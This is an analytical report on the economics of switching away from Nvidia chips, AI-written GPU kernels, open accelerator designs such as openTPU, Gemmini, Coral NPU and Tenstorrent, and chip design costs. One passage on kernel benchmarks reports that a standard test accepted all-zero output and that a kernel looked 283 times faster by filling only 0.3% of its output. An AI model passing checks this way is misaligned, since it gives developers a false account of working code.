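Lost speed reduces the saving for as long as the buyer uses the chips. If the ported software runs at 80% of full speed, the buyer needs 1.25 times as many chips and pays 0.7 × 1.25 = 87.5% of what it paid before, so the saving falls from 30% to 12.5%. At 70% of full speed, the saving disappears.

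Six idle months cost the larger buyer $35 million and the smaller one $3.5 million, because the cost of delay depends on how many chips each has bought. Porting costs each of them $20 million. A company that spends billions on chips should therefore worry more about delay and lost speed than about the cost of rewriting code.

A rival could plausibly offer a 30% discount. Advisor Perspectives puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%, roughly 20 percentage points above its nearest rivals'. If a rival with a 55% margin sold a chip that cost the same to make, its price would be 44% lower. Nvidia could match a 30% discount and still have a 64% margin, so a customer may be able to save money by threatening to leave. In August 2026, however, Nvidia was raising prices, and had told some of its biggest customers that servers containing its AI chips would cost over 15% more in many cases.

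### Which developers have moved?

By this rule, the largest buyers should be the first to adopt other chips, and they have been. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on chips would recover even a $2 billion porting cost in eight months at a 30% discount. According mostly to Advisor Perspectives, all of the largest developers now use or have ordered several kinds of chip.

| Company | Alternatives to Nvidia | Remaining ties to Nvidia |
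|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chips from Google, Amazon and AMD | Reducing its reliance |
| OpenAI | Chips from AMD and Cerebras, its own chip, and TPUs on order | Trains its models on Nvidia GPUs |
| Google | TPUs, which provide about four-fifths of its capacity | Still buys GPUs |
| Amazon | Its own Trainium chips | About a quarter of its capital spending |
| Meta | Its own MTIA chips and deals with many other suppliers | Spending on Nvidia rose in 2026 |

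Among AI developers that don't sell chips, Anthropic has gone furthest in reducing its dependence on one vendor. It already uses AMD's MI355X, according to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026). Half of the new MI450 order is due in the first half of 2027.

AMD has helped cover its customers' switching costs. It will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (Constantin, *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*, 2026). The companies will also work together for several years on using Claude to speed up AMD's software development (Evertiq, *Anthropic to deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD Instinct MI450 chips*, 2026). In 2025, as part of a supply deal, AMD gave OpenAI an option to acquire 10% of AMD's shares. Because of these incentives, Anthropic's and OpenAI's orders are weaker evidence that AMD's chips are competitive than ordinary purchases would be.

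Amazon and Meta have added other chips but still buy from Nvidia. Amazon rents GPUs to its cloud customers, so some of its spending on Nvidia reflects their dependence on CUDA rather than its own. Meta already has software that moves models between GPUs and its own chips, so its continued purchases probably have more to do with performance and supply. The big cloud companies are building data centres faster than any one supplier can fill them.

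Running a finished model is usually easier to move to another vendor's chip than training one. The developer can port a fixed set of operations once and then save money on every request. OpenAI is taking this approach with its own chip, which will at first only run models.

There is much less evidence that smaller customers have switched. Blake describes a July 2026 survey by VentureBeat in which 39.4% of 170 respondents planned to evaluate accelerators from companies other than Nvidia within a year. That was 14 percentage points more than were considering Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, but a company that evaluates a chip may not adopt it. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that rivals' chips were starting to win over customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Its example is Cirrascale,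 a cloud provider with 25 data centres.

Research groups may find it harder to switch vendors, because they often have old code and small budgets. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues, 2026) lists adapting established software to modern accelerators among the practical challenges in simulating atoms and molecules.

### Making software portable

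One way developers can reduce the work of porting software to another closed chip is to translate their CUDA code. AMD's open-source software stack, ROCm, includes a programming interface called HIP that closely copies CUDA's. For instance, the CUDA function for reserving memory is cudaMalloc, and the HIP equivalent is hipMalloc. AMD's conversion tools can make most of these substitutions automatically, but the converted code may run slowly or even give wrong results. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI355X uses groups of 64, so an engineer has to rework any kernel that depends on the group size.

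Developers can also write kernels in a language that isn't specific to one vendor. In Triton, an open-source language, the programmer describes what to do with a block of data, and a compiler divides the work among threads. The same source code can run on several vendors' chips if each vendor supplies a good compiler.

Developers who use only standard PyTorch operations can leave the kernels to the chip vendor. Google first offered PyTorch on TPUs in 2020 through a compiler called XLA, which translates large parts of a model at once. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), this worked poorly because developers had to mark the parts of their code to compile, wait a long time for the compiler and do without PyTorch's usual mode, which runs each operation immediately and makes mistakes easier to find. A Google engineer quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, said that using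 TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult".

Google and Meta built TorchTPU to replace that system, and Google published its code in October 2026. In principle, a developer can run a PyTorch program on Google's TPU chips by changing the device name from "cuda" to "tpu". The team tested this on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use TorchTPU to train and run models. The same week, Amazon released a public test version of a similar tool, TorchNeuron, for its Trainium chips, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

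Changing one word lets a model written for GPUs run on a TPU, but Simpson concedes that it won't reach the TPU's peak speed without further work, because its matrix sizes and the way it is split across chips may suit GPUs better. Some models need new kernels, and writing kernels specifically for TPUs in turn makes it harder for a developer to leave Google.

### How well do AI-written kernels carry over?

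Language models can now write many kernels, which could make porting much easier. Agarwal and colleagues asked several models to write kernels for 56 basic operations on an Nvidia GPU. GPT-5.6 got 91% right, and 22 of its kernels ran faster than PyTorch's own, typically by about a quarter. The best open-weight model got only 30% right. One small model solved 11% of the problems in Triton but none in CUDA, mostly because its CUDA code would not compile. If stronger models show the same pattern, AI tools could encourage developers to use Triton, the more portable language.

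*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can write kernels for chips other than Nvidia's. The agents were asked to write Triton kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six platforms: Nvidia's, those of the Chinese vendors Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two unnamed ones. The coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote correct kernels for 92% of the operations on Nvidia and for 83% to 96% on the others.

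The kernels' speed varied more. On five platforms, including Nvidia's, Claude Code's correct kernels ran at 80% to 89% of the speed of each platform's built-in versions. On one of the unnamed platforms, they ran at 18%. If a whole workload slowed down that much, no plausible discount would make up for it.

Weaker systems had more trouble. AutoKernel, an agent designed to write kernels, got 87% right on Nvidia with the GLM-5.0 model but only 25% on Iluvatar CoreX. Some of the failures came from Iluvatar's software, which lacked features that at least 10 of the 110 operations needed, and from its compiler, which sometimes hung or crashed. A better AI model can work around some of these faults, but the vendor has to fix them.

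Claude Code used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on the other platforms as on Nvidia, but the extra tokens cost little. The whole study used over 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or roughly $1.30 per million tokens. At that average price, the 173 million tokens that Claude Code used on the most demanding platform would cost about $230. Even ten times that amount would be far less than the $20 million in the earlier example.

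A full port involves much more than these 110 operations. On 50 specialised operations from vLLM, Claude Code got only 68% right, even on Nvidia's hardware. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on 13 of the 50, including some that are central to running large language models.

Matrix multiplication is also hard to speed up. When Claude Code wrote replacements for cuBLAS routines, its correct kernels ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that AI-written kernels would make a whole language model only 1.3% to 2.5% faster, because at most 17% of its running time can be improved. They estimate 8.6% for a recommendation model. AI tools are therefore most useful for the many operations that are less common, and a rival vendor still has to supply very fast matrix multiplication itself.

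Developers who leave Nvidia have to retune their kernels, but they may also need to do so when they switch to a different Nvidia chip. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written kernels, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on Nvidia's A100, compared with 76% on its L20.

Testing could make up more of the cost of porting. Agarwal and colleagues found that the standard test in this field would accept an answer of all zeros for 4 of 60 problems. One kernel appeared to be 283 times faster than PyTorch because it had filled in only 0.3% of its output. A company that trusted such results could deploy a faulty model.

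Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so the best systems at the end of 2026 probably succeed more often than the studies found. Better models should help smaller customers most. If AI tools cut the cost of porting from $20 million to $5 million, the buyer spending $10 million a year would recover the expense in 20 months, soon enough to make switching worthwhile.

### What would an open chip design change?

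A customer moving to an open chip would still have to port its CUDA code, honour its existing contracts and refit its data centre. A new open accelerator would also start with fewer users than CUDA, ROCm or the TPU, so it would benefit less from network effects. The first move to an open chip would probably cost at least as much as a move to a closed one with mature software.

How much software contributes to a customer's lock-in depends on the customer's size and code. Developers who use only standard PyTorch operations can now try TPUs with very few changes. The largest companies can afford to port almost anything, and they stay with Nvidia mainly for performance and supply. Software probably holds back companies between these two groups the most, because they have written their own kernels but don't spend enough on chips to recover the cost of rewriting them. An open chip would help these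 companies only if it came with a good compiler and fast kernels.

Published RTL could make that software easier to write, because compiler engineers outside the company could see exactly how the chip handles each instruction without relying on the vendor's documentation. They would still have to write the software. A closed vendor can also get many of the same benefits by publishing detailed manuals and an open software stack, as AMD has done with ROCm.

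The larger advantage of an open design would come after the customer had moved to it. Suppose a company spends $20 million porting its software to TPUs and Google then raises its prices. The company must pay the higher price or spend about another $20 million porting to a different chip. If two vendors sold chips based on the same open design, the company could switch between them for little more than the cost of testing. This would work only if the two chips remained compatible, which most open licences don't require. Large developers already protect themselves by running their models on several vendors' closed chips, but they must maintain a separate set of tuned kernels for each chip.

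## Which open accelerator designs exist, and how fast are they?

Several complete accelerator designs are free to download, and at least one of them runs ordinary language models on real hardware. That design, published in October 2026, generates about 82 tokens a second from a very small model. It has less than 1% of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, and bandwidth matters more than how fast the design multiplies. Tenstorrent, the main company selling AI chips as an open alternative to Nvidia's, has much faster hardware. It publishes its software but charges for its processor core designs.

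| Design | What is published | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| NVDLA (Nvidia, 2017) | RTL and software | Inside some of Nvidia's own chips |
| Gemmini (UC Berkeley) | A program that generates RTL | Research test chips, FPGAs and simulation |
| Coral NPU (Google) | RTL and software | Blocks inside low-power chips |
| OpenTPU (UC Santa Barbara) | A hardware model in Python | Simulation, and an FPGA since 2026 |
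| openTPU (FeSens, 2026) | RTL and software | An FPGA card |
| Blackhole (Tenstorrent) | Software | Chips on sale |

### Designs from Nvidia, Berkeley and Google

Nvidia published one of the first complete open designs, NVDLA (Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator), in 2017. NVDLA is a block that runs image-recognition networks inside a larger chip, such as Xavier, Nvidia's processor for cars and robots. Nvidia released the RTL under its own permissive licence. The design comes in several sizes, the largest of which does 2,048 multiply-adds per cycle on 8-bit numbers, about 3% as many as Google's first TPU.

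Nvidia distributed NVDLA's compiler only as an executable until it published the source code in 2019, so for two years outsiders could change the circuit but not the software that prepared networks to run on it. NVDLA also has dedicated circuits for the operations that image networks used at the time, so it is poorly suited to today's language models.

Gemmini, a program developed at the University of California, Berkeley, writes the RTL for an accelerator after the user chooses the size of the systolic array, the number format and the amount of on-chip memory. The default array has 16×16 units and works alongside a RISC-V processor. Gemmini is useful for research because an engineer can change one feature and measure the effect on a whole system. Berkeley's researchers have had test chips made from its output, and its BSD licence allows companies to use the designs in closed products.

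Google's Coral NPU (neural processing unit) is a more recent design for devices such as earphones, smartwatches and augmented-reality glasses. Its RTL and software tools are on GitHub, whereas Google's older Coral Edge TPU, a small chip, is closed. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies may sell products based on the Coral NPU under the Apache 2.0 licence without paying Google. They may still have to pay other suppliers for the rest of the chip, such as a processor core or the circuits that connect it to memory.

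Google's open Coral NPU design uses the RISC-V instruction set and combines a simple control processor with vector and matrix units, although Google had not yet released the matrix unit when it announced the design. The *Coral NPU datasheet* lists person detection, image classification and small transformers among the design's uses. The chip company Synaptics has built the architecture into a commercial line of processors for connected devices.

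Google Research's *Coral NPU* reports that the base design performs around 512 billion operations a second and uses a few milliwatts. The first TPU's peak speed was about 180 times higher. The Coral design probably uses more than a few milliwatts at full speed, because even at 10 milliwatts it would perform about 51 trillion operations a second per watt, roughly 18 times what an H100 achieves at its peak. A few milliwatts is more plausible for a device that listens for a spoken command, which would run well below full speed most of the time.

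Google has also published Project Open Se Cura, a larger reference design for secure, low-power devices, with its RTL under Apache 2.0. Researchers from Google, Harvard and Purdue released CFU Playground (RISC-V International, 2022), which helps engineers add small accelerators to a processor on an FPGA, measure the result and try again. The academic PULP project has also published many low-power designs.

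### Re-creating Google's TPU

Google's 2017 paper on its first TPU gave enough detail for others to imitate the chip. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara wrote OpenTPU, a Python model of that chip. It reproduces how the hardware behaves, so students can follow data through the chip's array, but an ordinary computer has to simulate every step.

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *An Open Hardware TPU on Your Desk* (2026) describes how a lab member used AI coding agents to move OpenTPU onto a $300 FPGA board. The lab member set goals in plain English and reviewed the agents' changes. They began with simple exercises, such as blinking a light and sending bytes to the board and back. The agents then translated OpenTPU from Python into SystemVerilog in seven planned phases, covering the matrix unit, the weight memory, the instruction decoder, the activation logic and the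 link to the host computer. Within days, a simulation of the new code gave the same answer as the Python version for the same matrix multiplication.

Agents did well at the translation because the Python code was unambiguous and automatic tests caught their mistakes immediately. The physical board was harder because the manufacturer's design software sometimes reused outdated files and the USB chip behaved in ways that no simulation could reveal. The lab connected lights on the board to the circuit's internal states so that a person could see where the circuit had stopped. The agents also kept notes on what they had learned, totaling 48 entries by the end.

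In a test with 200 input vectors, the board did the computation about four times as fast as the Python simulator but finished the whole task only about twice as fast. If the simulator spent nearly all its time computing, computation took up about half of the board's total time. The rest was mostly USB delays, because each small batch of data had to travel to the board and back.

Those delays also explain why the board was slower than an ordinary processor on small inputs. The lab expects a board with a faster PCIe connection to come close to the full fourfold speedup. But that speedup is relative to a very slow Python simulator, so the faster board might still be slower than an ordinary processor. The experiment is better evidence that a small institution can now build working hardware than that the hardware is fast.

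Simplified open hardware implementations of Google's TPU exist, although the lab's article says that none are known. The article is right about faithful copies. *Tiny TPU* is an open teaching design in SystemVerilog, modelled on Google's first two generations. It has its own 88-bit instructions and a guide for readers who know only high-school mathematics.

### A chip designed largely by AI

The most complete open accelerator for language models is *openTPU*, by the GitHub user FeSens, who describes it as "developed by AI". It is unrelated to UCSB's project, despite the name. The repository contains the RTL, an instruction set, a simulator, a compiler and a profiler, which shows where the chip spends its time. An outsider can therefore trace a matrix multiplication from a line of Python down to individual wires, which outsiders can't do on a commercial GPU.

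The design runs on an FPGA card with 4 GiB of DDR3, a type of memory common in PCs in the early 2010s. According to PaPoo's *AIが自分のための推論チップを作るまで* (2026), a Japanese summary of the project, the card has run several current open-weight models and produced exactly the same tokens as the simulator. This shows that the physical circuit behaves as simulated, but it would not reveal a mistake that the agents had made in both the circuit and the simulator. For at least one model, Google's Gemma 4 E2B, the project also has an independent check, in which the card's output matched that of standard software from Hugging Face.

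The repository reports 82.1 tokens a second on LFM2.5-230M, a language model with 230 million parameters, using 4-bit weights. PaPoo gives 85.8, a difference too small to affect any comparison with commercial chips. With 8-bit weights, the card generates 59.0 tokens a second, or 52.3 when delays on the host computer are included. All these speeds are for a single user.

Larger models run more slowly, roughly in proportion to their size. The last column of this table shows each model's speed multiplied by the size of its weights, at one byte per parameter.

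| Model, with 8-bit weights | Parameters | Tokens per second | Weights used per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-230M | 0.23 billion | 59.0 | 13.6 GB |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 21.6 | 13.0 GB |
| LFM2-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 6.05 | 15.7 GB |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 5.00 | 15.0 GB |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 3.99 | 15.2 GB |

The card can also run some models that don't fit in its memory. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. openTPU fetches the experts it needs from the host computer's storage. It ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, at 3.95 tokens a second. That is slower than most people read, but notable for such an old card.

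### Why memory sets the limit

A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all the model's weights from memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, 230 million weights take up 115 MB. At 82.1 tokens a second, openTPU therefore reads at least

115 MB × 82.1 ≈ 9,400 MB, or 9.4 GB, per second.

The true figure is higher because openTPU's 4-bit format uses 4.25 bits per weight, including scaling factors, and the model's output layer stays at 8 bits to preserve accuracy. The 8-bit run gives a better estimate of how fast the card can read memory, 13.6 GB a second. If the card read at the same rate in the 4-bit run, it read about 165 MB per token.

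An H100 can read 3,350 GB a second from memory. That is about 250 times the card's rate in the 8-bit run and about 350 times the minimum rate for the 4-bit run. Nvidia's newer B300 can read about 8,000 GB a second.

The steady figures in the table's last column don't by themselves show that memory is the bottleneck, because a larger model needs more arithmetic as well as more data. Other measurements do point to memory:

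- The memory was busy for 82% to 94% of the time while the card generated text.
- Shrinking the weights from 8 bits to 4 made LFM2.5-230M about 40% faster, though the number of multiplications stayed the same.
- The card processed prompts at 295.6 tokens a second, five times as fast as it generated new ones. It can handle many tokens of a prompt together, so it reads each weight once and uses it several times.

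This imbalance also affects the most advanced chips. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain it with the roofline model, a standard way to calculate the highest speed a chip can reach on a given task:

speed ≤ the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak number of operations per second, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte it reads. Memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed when I is less than P/B.

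An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so P/B is about 590 operations per byte. When it generates text for one user, it multiplies each one-byte weight by one number and adds the result to a total, which is 2 operations per byte. At that rate it can use at most 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity, so doubling the number of multipliers would not speed it up.

A company that serves many users can keep the chip's multipliers much busier, because the chip can apply each weight it reads to all their requests. By this calculation, about 300 simultaneous users would fully occupy an H100's multipliers. But each user also needs a separate cache of intermediate results for the earlier text, which the chip has to reread for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, this cache grows from 1.3 GB after 4,000 tokens to 42.9 GB after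 128,000. At that length, four users' caches would take up more memory than the model's 140 GB of weights. Memory therefore often remains the limit even in a busy data centre.

Reading from memory also uses more energy than arithmetic. Fetching 8 bytes from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, according to Patel and Singh, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the processor.

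Noqta's *University of Toronto Students Burn MicroGPT Onto FPGA* reports that an open student design called TALOS-V2 generates 53,000 tokens a second on a board that costs about $300. The design is fast because its teaching model is small enough to fit on the FPGA itself, so it never has to wait for external memory. The students don't plan to attempt larger models. Because speed depends on model size, this figure can't be compared directly with those for accelerators running larger models.

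Bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed that real systems often fall short of. 0dev's *LFM 2.5 230M Runs at 1440 Tokens/Second* reports a demonstration of the same 230-million-parameter model on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. The card ran the model about 18 times as fast as openTPU, though it has nearly 70 times the bandwidth that openTPU used in its 8-bit run. The number of bits per weight may account for part of the difference. Very small models also tend to leave a large GPU idle between steps.

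The speed of an open accelerator often depends on hardware that isn't part of the published design. openTPU generates text slowly mainly because of the memory on its card. The same RTL, adapted to an FPGA with HBM, would probably run several times faster. But matching a data-centre chip would take much more HBM, as well as the circuits that connect that memory to the processor. Those circuits are usually closed, and designers buy them from specialist suppliers.

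### Tenstorrent's open software and closed cores

Tenstorrent, a Toronto company founded in 2016, comes closest to selling open accelerators on a commercial scale. It sells Blackhole accelerator cards, QuietBox desktop workstations and Galaxy servers for data centres. Its chief executive, Jim Keller, said, "We built one architecture and sell it at every size" (Dina, 2026, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*).

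*Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Tenstorrent's Tensix accelerator cores and Ascalon processors both use RISC-V and that the company also develops open-source software for them. Developers can therefore read and change the code that runs models on the chips, but not the circuits. Tenstorrent licenses its AI and processor designs to companies that make their own chips (Evertiq, *AI chip startup Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion in Series E*, 2026), and a design that customers must license from its owner is not open in the sense used here. Tenstorrent has also published a standard for connecting chiplets.

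News coverage can mislead readers about how open a chip design is. In *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips*, Rojas (2026) refers to the company's "open AI chip architecture", which a reader could take to mean that anyone may manufacture the chip. A report that any company has opened a full accelerator design is unproven unless the company's own site provides the RTL and an open licence.

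Paid licensing still gives customers more choice than a vendor that sells only finished chips does. A company could put Tensix cores in its own chip and run Tenstorrent's open software on it. But Tenstorrent sets the price and decides who gets a licence, so the customer would depend on a design supplier instead of a chip supplier.

The difference between Tenstorrent's open-source software and its licensed core designs could matter if the company were sold, which is a real possibility, since its latest funding round followed takeover talks. A new owner couldn't withdraw copies of the software that people already hold under an open-source licence, but it could raise the price of the core designs or stop licensing them to new customers.

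Tenstorrent's p150 card has one Blackhole chip and 32 GB of GDDR6, a type of memory found in many graphics cards. Its memory bandwidth is 512 GB a second. GDDR6 sits on the circuit board next to the chip, so Tenstorrent doesn't have to wait for HBM or the advanced packaging used with it. But Tenstorrent's chips read data much more slowly than those of its main rivals.

The next table applies the memory calculation to Phi-4-mini, whose 8-bit weights take up 3.8 GB. The last three figures are theoretical limits for a single user, and real speeds would be lower.

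| Hardware | Memory bandwidth | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| openTPU on its FPGA card | About 15 GB/s in use | 4 (measured) |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole p150 | 512 GB/s | At most 135 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 GB/s | At most 880 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 8,000 GB/s | At most 2,100 |

A Blackhole card has about 34 times the bandwidth that openTPU uses but less than a sixth of an H100's. Customers can connect several cards to get more bandwidth. The 32 chips in a Galaxy server have a combined bandwidth of about 16,000 GB a second, roughly that of five H100s or two B300s. To use all of it, the software has to divide a model evenly among the chips and keep them from waiting for each other, so good software is more important for Tenstorrent than for a vendor whose chips each have more bandwidth.

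Customers with their own CUDA kernels also have to rewrite them for Tensix cores, though the open-source software lets them add a missing feature without waiting for Tenstorrent.

In October 2026, Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion from investors including Fidelity, Morgan Stanley and the memory maker Sandisk. The round valued the company at $6.2 billion, up from $2.6 billion in December 2024. Tenstorrent plans to spend the money on deploying Galaxy servers and developing the designs it licenses. Move the Needle's *Tenstorrent raises $1.5bn to scale its alternative to Nvidia’s AI computing* (2026) adds that the company wants to manufacture in volume and expand its sales worldwide. Tenstorrent has announced no plans to build its own factory, so it will continue to rely on outside foundries.

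The investment shows that large funds take the company seriously, but it is small for this industry. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's AI products brought in about as much revenue every five or six days. Evidence of demand is also limited. Wheatley names two users of Galaxy servers. The data-centre company Equinix offers them to its own customers, and the trading firm Virtu Financial runs AI trading agents on them. Virtu also invested in the latest round, so its choice is weaker evidence than a purchase by a company with no stake.

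### Where open designs are useful now

Open designs are most clearly useful for teaching. A student can read Tiny TPU, change the size of its array and simulate the result, or follow a current language model through every layer of openTPU. Nvidia and Google offer nothing comparable for their data-centre chips. Researchers can test a new number format or memory layout on Gemmini without first designing the rest of an accelerator, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment on the same RTL.

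Low-power devices are the most promising commercial market for open designs. A smartwatch that recognises a spoken command needs a small model and very little memory bandwidth, so an open design doesn't have to compete with an H100. The Coral NPU is free to use, and a chip company can combine it with its own closed circuits. NVDLA offered much the same for cameras and robots almost a decade earlier, but did little to change who sells accelerators for data centres.

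The Harvard Library Innovation Lab is interested in FPGAs for preservation, because old data may be readable only with old software, which may run only on hardware that nobody makes any more. If an archive has an open description of that hardware, it can load a working copy onto an FPGA. The lab also sees a use for FPGAs in jobs that may be too large for a laptop but too specialised to justify a permanent cloud bill, such as searching millions of documents for exact matches. For these purposes, an institution may care more about running the same circuit for decades than about its speed.

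Running large models for many customers is still well beyond the fully open designs. In *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPU7x can run Qwen 3.5 397B at 100 tokens a second per user for about $0.18 per million tokens, counting both input and output, and that Nvidia's B200 can do so for about $0.22. Qwen 3.5 397B has about 1,700 times as many parameters as the small model that openTPU runs at 82 tokens a second.

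Training is even further away, because it depends much more on arithmetic. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so openTPU does roughly 136 billion operations a second when it processes a prompt with LFM2.5-230M. According to Patel and Singh, training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ operations. openTPU can't train models, but at its rate this many operations would take about 72,000 years, compared with about 10 years for a single H100 at its peak 16-bit speed. The H100 is about 7,000 times as fast by this measure, a much larger gap than in memory bandwidth.

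Developers shorten those 10 years by connecting thousands of chips, which requires very fast links and software that keeps working when individual chips fail. The fully open designs described here have neither. Tenstorrent sells servers that customers can join into large clusters, and Wheatley describes them as suitable for both training and running frontier models. But the company says it plans to use its new money to run open-weight language and video models that others have trained, using Galaxy servers.

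## Does an open design make it affordable to compete?

An open design might save a new chip company around $100 million, but most of the cost of an advanced accelerator would remain. Software takes the largest share of a typical design budget, and memory is the most expensive part of each chip. The saving matters most to companies that make few chips, which also find it hardest to get them manufactured.

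### Sharing the cost of common parts

Much of any chip consists of ordinary parts, such as control processors, on-chip networks and connections to peripherals, that take time to design but aren't why customers choose it. In *Open-Source Heterogeneous SoCs for AI*, Conti, Garofalo and colleagues (2024) argue that a company should take these parts from a public library and spend its money on what sets its chip apart. They work on PULP, an academic project that has published chip designs since 2013. Each company that downloads a block avoids paying to design it again, and Conti and colleagues call this kind of cost-sharing "automatic" because companies don't have to negotiate a joint project.

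PULP's accelerators share standard blocks for control and for moving data, and designers can reuse 30% to 60% of the code from one accelerator in the next. Other research groups have built PULP's technology into at least three AI chips. These are all low-power research chips, though, and universities did the original work. A company has less reason to pay for a block that its competitors can then use for free.

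Companies also share costs by buying licences. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate in *The EDA Primer* that only 20% to 30% of the RTL in most modern chips is custom. Engineers reuse the rest from earlier chips or license it from suppliers such as Arm and Synopsys. A licensed controller for a PCIe link costs a fraction of what the buyer would spend designing one, and the supplier has already tested it against the PCIe specification. An open block therefore saves a company the licence fee, which is much less than the cost of designing the block. Start-ups gain more than established firms because they have no earlier chips to reuse.

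Tenstorrent extends the argument to chiplets, the pieces of silicon that share a package. Its Open Chiplet Architecture, which it now promotes as Open Chiplet Atlas, is a public specification for connecting chiplets from different vendors. Tenstorrent's *The Open Hardware Revolution* (2025) promises "no lock-ins or licensing fees at any layer" and reports more than 50 partners. With such a standard, a company could design only the compute chiplet and buy a ready-made one to handle links to other chips.

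The specification is free, but companies still have to pay for the chiplets. Each chiplet needs interface circuits, called PHYs, to exchange signals at high speed with neighbouring chiplets or memory. PHYs are partly analogue, so specialists have to design them for a specific manufacturing process. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) suggests that PHYs may be the biggest obstacle to making chiplets more open. Combining chiplets also requires packaging, and advanced packaging is already scarce.

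PULP's largest chip, Occamy, is a good test of how much shared logic helps others build a chip. It has 432 RISC-V cores on two chiplets, uses HBM, and was made on a 12-nanometre process. Its designers published the logic, but they used commercial design software and HBM circuits that work only on that process. They designed it more for scientific computing than for AI.

### Where the money goes

The best-known estimate of the cost of designing a leading-edge chip is $725 million, from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), for a fairly large design on a 2-nanometre process. Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that this includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking that the design does what it should), which leaves $257 million for everything else.

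Most companies would spend less than IBS estimates, because IBS assumes that the company starts with no circuits or code of its own and uses no AI tools, whereas start-ups usually license what they can and design something smaller. Such estimates also tend to fall as a manufacturing process matures. The figure for 16- and 14-nanometre chips dropped from about $310 million to $106 million, according to Semiconductor Engineering. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported an estimated cost of $500 million for designing OpenAI's first accelerator chip.

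Besides the design cost, a company must pay to manufacture each chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of one Nvidia GPU. The table combines these unit costs with IBS's design costs, which refer to different chips.

| Cost | Estimate | Would an open design remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, RTL and layout | Up to $257 million | Partly, but not the layout |
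| Licensed circuit blocks | No separate figure | Partly, but not the memory interfaces |
| Verification | $154 million | Partly, if it comes with tests |
| Compiler and other software | $314 million | Only if it comes with an open software stack |
| Design software | No separate figure | No |
| Masks | Tens of millions of dollars a set | No |
| HBM | $2,900 a chip | No |
| Packaging, including failures | About $2,100 a chip | No |
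| Processor silicon | $900 a chip | No |
| Other parts | About $500 a chip | No |

Verification is harder to share than RTL. Engineers simulate the design with millions of random inputs and compare the results with a reference model, and they prove mathematically that some properties hold for every possible input. An open block can come with its own tests, but a company that changes the block or connects it to others has to verify the new design. Wong and colleagues say that verification takes up to 70% of the effort in some projects. In the IBS estimate, it is 21% of the total, or 37% excluding software.

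Masks are the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print a circuit. A company often needs more than one set, because the first version of an advanced chip rarely goes into production. An open design that others have already manufactured would carry less risk of a mistake, but only if the company uses the same manufacturing process and makes few changes.

An accelerator's RTL describes only one component, the processor silicon, which Epoch AI estimates made up about 13% of what the four largest US designers spent on components at the end of 2025. An open design doesn't reduce even that cost, because the foundry charges the same for a wafer whoever owns the circuits on it.

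### What the saving is worth per chip

The average cost of a chip is

c + F/N

where c is the cost of making one chip, F is the fixed cost of designing it and N is the number made. Suppose that F is $500 million, that an open design saves 20% of it, or $100 million, and that c is $6,400, as for the B200.

| Chips made | Cost per chip, closed design | Cost per chip, open design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
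| 10,000 | $56,400 | $46,400 | $10,000 (18%) |
| 100,000 | $11,400 | $10,400 | $1,000 (9%) |
| 1 million | $6,900 | $6,800 | $100 (1.4%) |
| 5 million | $6,500 | $6,480 | $20 (0.3%) |

The last row is roughly Nvidia's scale, since Epoch AI assumes between 4.5 and 5 million Blackwell chips in its cost model. An open design would save a company of that size almost nothing per chip, and Nvidia already has its own design blocks to reuse.

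The 20% saving is an assumption. With the IBS figures, a company would reach it if open blocks saved 40% of the verification budget and a third of everything else except software. An open compiler that saved a third of the software budget would add 14 percentage points to the total saving, so publishing the software could save almost as much as publishing the circuits.

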